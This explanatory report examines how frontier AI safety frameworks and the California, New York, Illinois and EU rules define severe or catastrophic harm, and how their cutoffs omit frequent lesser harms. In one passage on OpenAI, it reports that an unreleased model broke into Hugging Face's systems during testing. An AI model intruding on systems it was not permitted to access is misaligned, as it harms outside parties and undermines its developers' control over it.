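# Severity cutoffs in frontier AI safety frameworks and the frequent lesser harms they leave out

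## Risk, severity, frequency and frontier safety frameworks

A frontier safety framework is a document in which a developer of highly capable AI models says which dangers it will measure in its models and what safeguards it will then require. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and nine other developers have published one. Most of these frameworks cover only very grave outcomes, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or attack critical infrastructure. They mostly leave out harms that are less severe each time but happen far more often. The companies' approach is unusual, because safety engineers for aircraft, factories and medical devices usually weigh how often a harm occurs as well as how bad it is.

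### Harm, hazard, severity and frequency

Harm is a loss, such as a death, an injury or stolen savings. A hazard is a condition or behaviour that can lead to harm. If a chatbot tends to give wrong drug doses, that tendency is a hazard, and a patient's poisoning is the harm. Severity is how bad the harm from one occurrence is, in deaths, injuries, money or other loss. Frequency is how often the harm occurs in a stated period or number of uses. Engineers generally use the word "risk" for severity and frequency taken together.

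Roads and dams show how far apart the two can lie. Take an imaginary country with busy roads and one large dam. Each year 1,400 crashes kill one person and another 50 kill two. The dam has never failed, but its engineers think that a full collapse, which would drown 10,000 people, has a chance of one in 10,000 in any given year, and that a partial breach, which would drown 50, has a chance of one in 500. To compare the two, one can work out the expected loss, which is frequency multiplied by severity, added up over all the ways harm can occur:

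- Roads: (1,400 × 1) + (50 × 2) = 1,500 deaths a year.
- Dam: (1/10,000 × 10,000) + (1/500 × 50) = 1.1 deaths a year.

The roads are more than a thousand times worse by expected loss, but the dam is worse by severity, since its worst failure would kill 5,000 times as many people as the worst crash. Neither comparison is enough to decide what the country should do. The road figure is a count, and next year's will probably be close to it, while the dam figure is a judgement about an event nobody has seen. The engineers could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, though even then the dam's expected toll would be 110 deaths a year, far fewer than on the roads. Losing a whole town at once also does damage that a death count leaves out.

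Suppose that the country's safety ministry decides to consider only events that could kill hundreds of people at once. It has adopted a severity cutoff, a level of severity below which it does not consider a harm, however often that harm occurs. The ministry would still consider the full collapse of the dam, but not the partial breach or any road crash. Even if the number of crashes doubled, it would still leave them out, because no single crash would be any worse than before. A lesser harm here means any harm below the cutoff under discussion, which can include a death.

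Frequency matters for AI because so many people use the same few systems. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the second *International AI Safety Report*, put the number of people who use leading AI systems every week at 700 million or more. If some hazard in those systems hurt only one user in a million each week, it would hurt 700 people a week and more than 36,000 a year, one at a time. (The one-in-a-million rate is invented; the point is the multiplication.)

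### How a framework works, step by step

Companies name and arrange the parts of their frameworks differently, but most follow roughly the same sequence. Biological weapons are a useful example because they appear in eleven of the twelve frameworks compared in METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). METR is a research nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

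The company begins by choosing risk areas. Besides biological weapons, the usual choices are cyberattacks and the automation of AI research. Companies mostly fix this list in advance. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 assessment of the twelve documents, scored most companies close to zero on commitments to look for risks they had not already identified.

For each area, the company writes threat models, which describe how a model could lead to a particular harm. Meta's February 2025 framework, for instance, describes small groups of people with low or moderate skill becoming able to do complex biological and chemical laboratory work.

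The company uses the threat model to derive a capability threshold, a level of model ability at which it must add further safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework identifies the main foreseeable paths to severe harm, then asks what minimum set of abilities a model would need to enable someone to follow one of them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework sets its "High" threshold for biology at a model that can give meaningful help to a novice (anyone with a basic relevant technical background) in creating a known biological or chemical threat. These thresholds are defined by what a model can do. Companies consider deaths and damage earlier, when they decide which paths are harmful enough to include in the threat model, and some use a number of deaths or a sum of money to make that decision.

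Then the company tests the model. For biology, METR lists trials of how much the model helps novices, comparisons of its answers with experts' answers, and public laboratory question sets. Testers have to draw out everything the model can do, since it will look weaker than it is if it refuses a question or receives a poorly worded one. Seven of the twelve frameworks contained a commitment on this point.

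A model that reaches the threshold triggers two main kinds of safeguards. Security measures protect the model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can run the model without the company's controls. Deployment safeguards limit what customers can get from the model, for example by restricting who has access. METR found deployment safeguards in all twelve frameworks and weight security in eleven.

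The last step is the decision on release. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that has reached "High" until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks. At a higher level, "Critical", it also requires safeguards during development. Nine of the twelve frameworks had conditions for halting deployment, and eight had conditions for halting development.

Companies revise these frameworks often. By September 2026, six of the twelve companies had issued new versions since METR's comparison, according to a dated list in *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026). Meta's earlier version ruled out external release of a model at its "high" risk level, while the April 2026 version allows release if the company has strong evidence that its safeguards reduce the risk. Zhu compared the companies' successive versions and found that 230 of 306 material changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated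 them. The exact share should be treated with some caution, because a language model helped with the coding and no second person coded independently. Since the commitments change, it matters which version a quotation comes from.

### Marginal risk

In setting their thresholds, several companies count only marginal risk, the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools already allow. A chatbot that gives dangerous instructions adds little risk if a library book gives the same ones. OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021 and counts only "counterfactual" assistance, meaning help that a person could not have had otherwise. In its February 2025 framework, Meta asked whether a model would "uniquely enable" one of its threat scenarios. Google DeepMind measured the additional expected harm against a baseline without generative AI.

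How much a model appears to increase risk depends heavily on the baseline. With a fixed baseline such as 2021, the help that earlier chatbots gave does not count as already available, so the comparison captures the combined effect of several generations of models. A company that compared each new model only with last year's could find a small increase every time and miss the large cumulative increase.

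Marginal risk and severity are separate tests, and a hazard can meet one without meeting the other. A model that made petty fraud much easier would add a good deal of marginal risk, but the harm would be of low severity. Weapons development can involve harm of the highest severity, yet a model would add almost no marginal risk if it gave an expert weapons team only information the team already had.

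A framework covers the whole company, but *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, with evidence, that one system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it.

### Where the focus on "severe" risk came from

The restriction to grave harms goes back to the first policies. METR, called ARC Evals until December 2023, introduced the idea of such policies that year, and Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy on 19 September. A week later METR published a post on the policies' basic components and why it found them promising for reducing "catastrophic risks from AI". OpenAI adopted its Preparedness Framework before the end of 2023, and Google DeepMind published its Frontier Safety Framework on 17 May 2024.

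The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* described a somewhat wider version of the idea, called "responsible capability scaling", in which a company assesses risks, sets thresholds in advance and commits to particular safeguards. The purpose was to manage the risks of current systems as well as prepare for more dangerous future risks.

Severe risk became the common standard on 21 May 2024, the opening day of the AI Seoul Summit, when the UK and South Korean governments announced the voluntary Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies, including Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and the Chinese developer Zhipu.ai, agreed to publish "a safety framework focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France in early 2025. The full text, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commits each company to set thresholds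 at which severe risks, without adequate mitigation, "would be deemed intolerable". The company must also explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of intolerable situations. If it cannot keep the risks below the thresholds, it commits "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

The text defines "frontier AI" (general-purpose models that match or exceed the most advanced ones) and "home governments", but not "severe". It lets companies base thresholds on model capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the deployment context or other factors. "Severe risk" could mean a high combination of frequency and severity, in which case a very common moderate harm might qualify, or it could mean any chance of a very bad outcome. OpenAI and Google DeepMind wrote their thresholds around "severe harm" and Meta around a "catastrophic outcome", which puts all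 three closer to the second reading.

METR noted in March 2025 that there was no consensus on what level of risk is acceptable. Definitions were still vague nine months later, when *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored every company below 25% on defining how much risk it will tolerate, partly because words such as "severe" and "acceptable" often had no measurable meaning.

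The Seoul text covers lesser harms in a separate paragraph, where the signatories affirm good practices such as helping users recognise AI-generated images and sound, reporting inappropriate uses of a model, and prioritising research on societal risks. None of these comes with a threshold or a promise to stop. At least one signatory emphasised the more frequent harms from the start. In the UK government's press release for the announcement, *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024), Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, named disinformation, data security and bias among the most pressing concerns. He wanted the industry to keep every kind of risk in view but to put most of its work into the ones "most likely to create problems". Cohere's own framework later covered malware, child sexual exploitation, discriminatory outputs and insecure code.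 METR singles out this framework and NVIDIA's as not focused solely on catastrophic risk.

The governments at Seoul, like the companies, used the word "severe". According to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul* (2024), 27 nations agreed to develop shared thresholds for severe risks, including help with building biological and chemical weapons.

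### How many companies have a framework

The French deadline prompted five companies to publish frameworks between 3 and 17 February 2025: Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI (in draft) and NVIDIA. METR counted twelve companies with a framework in March 2025 and the same twelve in December: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA.

The latest count, from September 2026, is still twelve companies. Zhu collected every public version of the frameworks from developers that published one after Seoul, and found the same companies as on METR's list. Zhu started from that group and did not search for new companies, so there could be a thirteenth. Bengio and colleagues also give the number twelve, but they counted companies that published or updated a framework during 2025.

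Four more organisations joined the original sixteen signatories, bringing the total to twenty. In December 2025, METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, named six that had published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, Minimax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. IBM had summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. METR includes neither among the twelve signatories it lists as having frontier AI safety policies.

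The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but legislators have since built on them. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report with Scott Singer as lead writer, describes California's Senate Bill 53, a 2025 law on frontier AI, as trusting companies to design their own risk management while giving public bodies the means to check it. A company's decision about which harms are severe enough to include therefore now also affects what a regulator will look at. A developer can keep every promise in its framework while one of its products causes a harm that falls below the cutoff but hurts people in thousands of separate incidents a year.

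## The severity thresholds companies have set

Anthropic's first policy, published in September 2023, limited its commitments to catastrophic risks and gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of their scale (Anthropic, 2023). OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), published three months later, used the same dollar figure but gave the human toll only as "many individuals". The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), changed this to "thousands". The definition in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now at version 3.4, no longer contains any figures, and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) contains none either.

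| Company | Document | Date | Words used | Deaths or injuries | Money | Is there a number? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 1.0 | 19 September 2023 | "catastrophic risks", "large-scale devastation" | Thousands of deaths | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes, as examples |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework (Beta) | 18 December 2023 | "catastrophic risk" | Severe harm to, or death of, "many individuals" | Hundreds of billions of dollars | For money only |
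| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework 2 | 15 April 2025 | "severe harm" | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars | Yes |
| Google | Frontier Safety Framework 3.1 | 17 April 2026 | "severe harm", "severe scale" | None | None | No |
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy 3.4 | 8 July 2026 | "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" | None in the definition; COVID-19 is the yardstick for one threshold | None | No |

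Even the thresholds with numbers are imprecise. "Thousands" could mean 2,000 or 9,000, so two careful people could disagree about whether a given disaster meets the threshold.

### OpenAI

In December 2023 OpenAI defined catastrophic risk as any risk that could lead to harm of this size, including existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival). Because the definition set a minimum size but no minimum probability, it included very unlikely disasters and excluded smaller harms that were certain to happen.

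The same document did cover smaller harms. OpenAI rated each risk area low, medium, high or critical, and its "medium" level for persuasion described a model whose writing was about as persuasive as an ordinary newspaper opinion piece. OpenAI noted that such a model would significantly help with typical scams and spear phishing (fraud by messages tailored to the victim). But a medium rating did not hold up a release, because OpenAI's rule allowed it to deploy any model that scored medium or below once safeguards were in place.

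OpenAI removed the low and medium levels in version 2, saying they had played no part in how it ran the framework. It also moved persuasion out of the framework, to be handled through its rules for model behaviour, its ban on political campaigning with its tools and its investigations of misuse. Under the new definition, harm was severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people, or if the economic damage reached the same sum as before. In a footnote on the first page, OpenAI gave this definition and said it had set a high bar so that "the most severe risks receive attention commensurate with their magnitude", and that its other safety work addressed many harms below that level.

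The footnote supports having a separate process for the gravest risks. It does not explain why the line is at thousands of people when hundreds would also have been a very high bar, or indicate how much attention the company gives the lesser harms elsewhere.

Frequency does count in OpenAI's framework for harms above the severity cutoff. OpenAI associates its "High" level in biology with a greater "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks using known biological or chemical agents, and its "Critical" level with a new agent that could kill millions. OpenAI would therefore treat a model as more dangerous if it made an already grave kind of attack more common, even without evidence that any single attack would be worse.

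OpenAI expected to update version 2 of its framework before any of its models reached Critical. On 18 August 2026 it announced a rewrite because, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds in a document that mostly dated from 2023. OpenAI had concluded that a forthcoming model, Astra, might be at the critical level for cybersecurity. Another unreleased model had, during testing, broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI described its new measures as part of a broader tightening of standards, not simply a reaction to the break-in. Outside organisations will take part in the revision, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

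Sources disagree about who inside OpenAI is responsible for the document. The Next Web wrote that OpenAI had dissolved its preparedness team in July. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, traced that claim to the Financial Times and reported OpenAI's reply that the team still exists.

On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that Astra had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first of its models to do so. The post still linked to the April 2025 update of the framework, so OpenAI seems to have reached Critical before finishing the revision it had expected to make first, and to have judged Astra under the 2025 definition of severe harm. Later that autumn, *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) set out changes to OpenAI's process, including safety cases, a safety review before a model moves from one stage to the next, and stronger evidence during training that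 a model behaves as intended. OpenAI would still have to lower or reword its definition of severe harm to bring lesser harms into the framework, because better reviews would not do so by themselves.

### Anthropic

Besides size, the 2023 definition required that the devastation be "directly caused by an AI model" and that it would not have happened without the model. In a footnote, Anthropic added that the worst catastrophes could be far larger than its figures, and that it meant direct damage, not broader changes in society in which AI plays an indirect part. It called those changes important but outside the document's scope. Other teams and policies covered misinformation, bias, toxic output and customer privacy.

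By May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) was at version 2.2. Its introduction describes the policy as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of "catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. Anthropic again acknowledged other risks and referred readers to its usage policy, which bans using its models for fraud, misinformation or incitement to violence.

The current wording dates from the third generation of the policy, which began in February 2026. In version 3.4, Anthropic uses "catastrophic risk" for the gravest harms that advanced AI could cause, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems". Anthropic says it uses the term "in its plain meaning rather than adopting any specific statutory definition". The company's main safety policy gives no number for the term, and Anthropic deals with laws that do, such as California's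 SB 53, in separate compliance documents.

Taken literally, the examples in the new definition are much graver than those in the old one. An attack that killed 5,000 people would clearly have met the 2023 figures. It is a matter of opinion whether such an attack would fundamentally destabilise global systems, and most attacks of that size probably would not. The policy's threshold for models that could help a well-funded team develop new chemical or biological weapons also uses a much higher benchmark than thousands of deaths. Anthropic has in mind weapons with consequences "comparable to or worse than those of COVID-19", which killed millions.

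The COVID-19 comparison applies only to new weapons, though, so it doesn't show that Anthropic has raised its whole cutoff a thousandfold. A separate threshold for known weapons covers models that could significantly help people with an undergraduate science background to make and use weapons "with serious potential for catastrophic damages". Small groups using known weapons would usually do less damage than a pandemic, so the company presumably still counts some events far below that scale. It gives no figure, so outsiders can't tell how far below.

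The changelog attached to version 3.4 omits the change in the definition of catastrophic risk, although it links to a separate explanation of version 3.0, a complete rewrite. Anthropic (2026), on its page listing the policy's versions, describes that rewrite as introducing regular Risk Reports that "quantify risk across all our deployed models". If a company estimates the chance of a catastrophe without saying how many deaths count as one, readers can't compare its estimate with another company's.

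### Google DeepMind, Meta and the other companies

Google DeepMind uses "severe" throughout its framework. Version 3.1 introduced a glossary that defines capability levels, safety cases and types of deployment, but not severity. The same version added a lower tier for "significant but not severe" harm, and Google has not published where the boundary between significant and severe lies.

Google's thresholds for misuse refer to "additional expected harm at severe scale". "Expected" suggests multiplying harm by its likelihood, in which case many moderate harms could add up to a severe total, unless "severe scale" describes each incident. The cyber threshold points to the narrower, per-incident reading, since it covers help with "high impact" attacks. The threshold for harmful manipulation, which Google marks as exploratory, points to the wider, cumulative reading, because it concerns a model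 that systematically changes people's beliefs and behaviour over many interactions.

Companies have clearly borrowed from one another in setting these thresholds. Anthropic and OpenAI use the same sums of money. In 2023 OpenAI acknowledged the work of organisations that had published responsible scaling policies, and it says Meta's February 2025 framework, which uses the term "catastrophic outcome", partly shaped its criteria for choosing risk areas.

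Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA were among the companies that scored poorly on defining tolerable risk in the December 2025 assessment. The lack of a usable definition is therefore common across the industry, though the companies differ a good deal in what they cover.

### Deaths, injuries and causes

Small differences in wording can decide whether a disaster meets a company's threshold. A chemical release that killed 400 people and left 2,600 with permanent lung damage would fall short of the thousands of deaths specified in Anthropic's 2023 policy, but it would meet OpenAI's 2025 definition, which also counts grave injuries. OpenAI's 2023 phrase, "severe harm", was broader and might have covered a psychiatric crisis or financial ruin. "Grave injury" suggests physical harm, though OpenAI does not define it.

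The phrase "directly caused" also limits which harms the 2023 policy covers. It must still include some harms in which a person is the more direct cause, such as an attack by a terrorist who used a chatbot's advice, because Anthropic named deliberate misuse as one of its two main sources of catastrophic risk. Anthropic's footnote indicates that the phrase excludes harms that come about through a broad social process with many other causes. For example, if AI-written articles persuaded many parents not to vaccinate their children and thousands died of measles, the policy would not cover those deaths.

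A looser condition, such as "materially contributed", would be more likely to include the measles deaths, because the articles would only have to be a substantial part of the explanation. But investigators applying it would have to estimate how many parents would have refused the vaccine anyway, which is difficult even with good data. With the strict wording, companies avoid that work but leave out harms that reach people through other people's beliefs and habits.

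### One event or a running total

For common lesser harms, the most important part of the definition is whether a company counts each incident separately or adds them together. If the hypothetical hazard that hurt one weekly user in a million, or more than 36,000 people a year, caused grave injuries, the yearly total would be many times OpenAI's "thousands", but each incident would still involve only one person.

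Anthropic specified in 2023 that its threshold referred to "events" of the stated size, not to the combined harm of smaller ones. OpenAI's definition mentions neither an event nor a period of time, and the rest of its document supports both readings. One of its five criteria for tracking a risk is that the harm must be felt immediately or be impossible to remedy, which fits a single disaster better than a slow accumulation of injuries. In cybersecurity, however, its High level describes the risk that a model could automate existing attacks and increase their volume. An ordinary cyberattack costs far less than hundreds of billions of dollars, so that risk mostly makes sense as severe harm if OpenAI is adding up many attacks.

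If OpenAI adds up the harm from cyberattacks, it needs a reason not to add up the harm from fraud or bad medical advice. One reason may be that criminals can automate attacks within days and the damage could overwhelm defenders before they adapt, whereas a company can usually detect and correct a pattern of bad advice. But that reason concerns how quickly the harm spreads and whether it can be controlled, not how large the total is.

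### Money against lives

Both companies that gave figures treated a human toll and a sum of money as alternative ways of reaching the same level. Dividing one by the other gives the value per life that the definition implies:

- 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, the lowest literal readings of both phrases: $100 million per death.
- 9,000 deaths and $200 billion: about $22 million per death.
- 2,000 deaths and $900 billion: $450 million per death.

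The US Department of Transportation values each prevented death at roughly $13 million when it weighs the costs and benefits of safety rules. All three results are higher, and the first, which is the most natural reading, is nearly eight times as high. At the department's figure, $200 billion is equivalent to about 15,000 deaths.

The result makes the cutoff harder for financial harm to reach than for deaths. A wave of AI-assisted fraud that cost its victims $150 billion would fall below the cutoff, even though at $13 million per life the loss is equivalent to more than 11,000 deaths, which would be well above it. OpenAI's definition widens the gap, because 2,000 grave injuries without any deaths also meet it.

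The companies probably picked two round figures that anyone would recognise as catastrophic and joined them with "or", without intending an exchange rate. Economic damage on that scale would usually cost lives too, for example if an attack shut down a power grid for weeks, so the two figures might often describe the same event. Still, the calculation shows that the money figure excludes a great deal, and fraud is one of the harms AI could most easily make common without killing anyone.

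### Why the definitions are hard to measure against

Replacing a vague word such as "severe" with a number only partly solves the problem that the December 2025 assessment identified, because companies define severity by real-world outcomes but test what a model can do in a laboratory. They need several other quantities to estimate a death toll from a test result.

Suppose, as an invented example, that ten groups a year try to make a biological weapon, and that a new model raises each group's chance of success from 1% to 3%. The model then adds 10 × 0.02 = 0.2 successful attacks a year, or one every five years. A typical attack would fall below a cutoff of thousands of deaths if it killed 300 people, but above it if it killed 3,000. A good trial with volunteers might estimate the rise from 1% to 3%, but it would give no information about the number of groups and very little about how many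 people the weapon would kill.

The companies use capabilities as a stand-in for outcomes. OpenAI tracks a risk only if it can build tests that "closely track the potential for the severe harm", and it decides in advance what scores would suggest that a model has reached a threshold. The final decision still rests on the "holistic judgment" of its Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders that considers all the evidence. Google also accepts that its assessments will often involve some subjective analysis. In 2023 OpenAI called its own estimates of the levels from medium to critical "speculative".

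Precise thresholds have been difficult to keep even for capabilities, which should be easier to measure than deaths. Anthropic's threshold for models that automate AI research depends partly on whether AI progress has doubled in speed. In February 2026, Anthropic conceded on its policy updates page that showing a model had not crossed an earlier version of the threshold required assessments "more subjective than we would like". It revised the threshold in April and again in July, and wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", meaning difficult to turn into something one can check.

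The wording still matters despite these difficulties. A number in the definition would let outsiders check which scenarios a company had left out and, after a disaster, whether the harm was one the company had promised to prevent. Anthropic's "plain meaning" avoids false precision, but it leaves both judgements to Anthropic. The company acknowledges a version of this problem when it writes that one developer's idea of good risk assessment "may be very different from another's". It would prefer that third parties, possibly under national regulation, decide which developers must make a case for the safety of their systems and whether the case is good enough.

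## Severity thresholds in law

California, New York and Illinois have passed frontier AI laws that define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets a higher threshold of thousands of people killed or seriously injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The European Union's AI Act gives no figure, and a risk can meet its definition of systemic risk partly because the model reaches many people.

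### The definition in California, New York and Illinois

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The law applies to developers that use more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million. *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) requires these larger developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to comply with it, so a developer that violates its framework also violates the law.

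The state laws count a serious injury the same as a death when measuring the size of the harm, so an accident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would meet the size threshold. Dividing $1 billion by 50 people gives $20 million a person, compared with the $100 million implied by the most natural reading of OpenAI's figures. The state laws are therefore much less weighted against financial harm.

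The risk must also be "foreseeable and material", though the law attaches no probability to "material", and the model must "materially contribute" to the harm, a looser condition than Anthropic's 2023 "directly caused". However, SB 53 covers the harm only if the model was doing one of these things:

- giving expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
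- acting without meaningful human oversight in a way that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it;
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Under this list, helping a person do harm counts only if the harm involves one of the four kinds of weapon. Helping someone build an ordinary bomb that killed 60 people would not count, even though the death toll would be high enough. Helping a hacker who directs the attack himself would not count either.

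An earlier draft of the bill was broader on this point. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, describes a version that covered a model's capacity to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack" and crimes committed with "limited human intervention". By the hearing on 11 September, according to the committee, legislators had narrowed the bill to meet opponents' concerns, with changes that included tighter definitions and new exemptions.

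One of those exemptions is a version of the marginal-risk test. SB 53 excludes risks from information that is publicly accessible in a substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model". Instructions from earlier chatbots therefore don't count as already available. OpenAI's fixed 2021 baseline has the same effect.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act originally set a threshold of 100 or more people killed or seriously injured, or at least $1 billion in damage, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). The legislature then replaced the text, and the governor signed the amending bill on 27 March 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* now contains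 California's figures, list of conduct and exemptions, and will take effect on 1 January 2027. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* also describes the two states' definitions as the same.

Illinois copied the definition too, in Senate Bill 315. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill on 6 July 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires large developers to file a disclosure statement with the state from that date, but gives them until 1 January 2028 to publish a framework and begin annual independent audits.

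All three states exclude a fall in the value of a company's shares from the damage that counts toward the $1 billion threshold. Without that exclusion, a model could meet the threshold by causing a stock-market scare and no other damage.

The 50-person threshold could last for some time. SB 53 requires California's Department of Technology to recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer, but not the definition of catastrophic risk. The offices that administer the New York and Illinois laws must include in their annual reports, due from 2028 and 2029 respectively, any changes they recommend to any part of their state's law.

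### The single-incident condition

In July 2025, SB 53 covered harm to more than 100 people from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". By September, legislators had halved the number and deleted "scheme, or course of conduct". The lower number brought in smaller disasters, but the deletion made it harder to include harm that a model causes in many separate places. A year-long fraud campaign would probably have counted as a scheme, but it is much less clear that it counts as a single incident. SB 53 does not define "incident" on its own, so a court may eventually have to decide.

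These invented cases show how the conditions combine. In each, the developer could foresee the event, the risk was material and the model contributed materially to the harm.

| Case | More than 50 people or $1 billion? | Listed conduct? | Single incident? | Covered? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A model gives a group expert help with a gas attack that kills 4 people and seriously injures 60 | Yes | Yes, help with a chemical weapon | Yes | Yes |
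| An unsupervised AI agent steals $1.2 billion from one bank in an afternoon | Yes | Yes, theft | Yes | Yes |
| A criminal directs a model step by step through a cyberattack on a hospital network, and 80 patients die | Yes | No, because a person supervises the model | Yes | No |
| An unsupervised agent carries out 400,000 scams, each costing the victim $5,000 | Yes, if added together ($2 billion) | Yes, theft by false pretense | Doubtful | Doubtful |
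| A chatbot gives wrong drug doses in separate conversations, and 300 people die in a year | Yes, if added together | No | No | No |

The case with the most deaths is the furthest from being covered. Lowering the threshold from 50 to 10, or even to one, would not bring it in, because the chatbot's mistake is not on the list of qualifying conduct. To include lesser harms in these laws, legislators would have to change both which kinds of conduct qualify and how they add up harm.

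### The European Union's definition

The EU Artificial Intelligence Act defines "systemic risk" as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models and has a significant impact on the EU market. The impact can come from the models' reach, or from actual or foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The risk must also be able to spread "at scale across the value chain", which includes the products that other companies build on a model. The Act's duties for general-purpose AI models have applied since 2 August 2025.

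The definition has no minimum number of victims and no single-incident condition, so a regulator could in principle count harms that happen one at a time. The European Commission's *Article 3*, the official online copy of the definitions, defines "risk" as the combination of a harm's probability and severity, so how often a harm occurs is part of the risk. The act's examples also include much less dramatic events than those in the state laws. The EU Artificial Intelligence Act's *Recital 110*, part of the explanatory text that precedes the articles, mentions major accidents and disruption of critical sectors, but also the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". It adds that systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach.

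The imaginary hazard described earlier hurts one weekly user in a million, or more than 36,000 people a year. No state law would cover it unless a court treated those injuries as one incident. The European definition could cover it, since the total depends directly on the model's reach. But that definition also requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities, meaning those of the most advanced models. If much smaller models made the same mistake just as often, a company could argue that the risk did not meet this requirement and so was not systemic.

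The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice turns the definition into a procedure. Companies can sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the act. According to an analysis by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, a company must identify possible systemic risks before a major release, estimate how likely and how severe they are, and decide whether each is acceptable. If any is not, the company adds safeguards and repeats the process.

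Signatories have to consider a broad range of risks when they make their list. ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) describes an appendix to the Code that includes risks to public health, safety, fundamental rights and societal well-being, such as harm to democratic processes. But the Code requires every signatory to assess only four specific risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of control; cyber offence; and harmful manipulation. Each company decides whether any other risk counts as systemic.

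METR's *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, is mostly adapted from the Code, but its scope is narrow, with the stated aim of addressing "potential catastrophic risks". The Code's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) is limited too. It is relevant only to providers of models with systemic risk and does not cover AI systems, such as an app built on a model. Signatories should consider the software around their models where they can reasonably foresee it, but the maker of a companion app has no duties under the chapter.

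### OpenAI's two definitions

OpenAI now defines severe harm differently for regulators than for its own use. In May 2026 it published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is its published framework under SB 53 and the public summary of its framework under the European Code. The document defines systemic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of severe harm, including the risk that a model will materially contribute to "greater than 50 fatalities" or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. The Preparedness Framework, which is still in use, sets a threshold at least 40 times as high for the number of people harmed and 200 times as high for financial losses.

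OpenAI says the newer document exists to meet legal requirements, while the Preparedness Framework defines the company's own approach to the most serious risks. Because the Preparedness Framework is meant to advance the science of managing severe risks and reflect the company's evolving practices, OpenAI writes, it "may use different definitions of catastrophic risk". OpenAI also notes that the Preparedness Framework, unlike the newer document, does not depend on the amount of computing power used in training.

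This reasonably explains why a company would keep two documents, but not why its own threshold should be the higher one. OpenAI adds that its internal practices sometimes go beyond what the law requires. That may well be true of its tests or safeguards, but its definition of severe harm leaves out some harms that the law covers.

OpenAI also slightly misstates the legal figure, mentioning only deaths, whereas the state laws count people killed or seriously injured. The gas attack in the table, with 4 deaths and 60 serious injuries, would meet the statutory figure but not OpenAI's. The difference probably has little legal effect, because OpenAI introduces the figure with "including" and also commits to managing catastrophic risks "as defined under" the California law.

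The lower number seems to have changed OpenAI's testing very little. For chemical and biological weapons, the second of three risk tiers in the new document is essentially the Preparedness Framework's "High" threshold, which concerns help for novices. The definitions start at 50 deaths and at thousands, yet they lead to the same capability threshold, perhaps because a model that could help a novice kill 50 people with a biological agent might also help one kill thousands.

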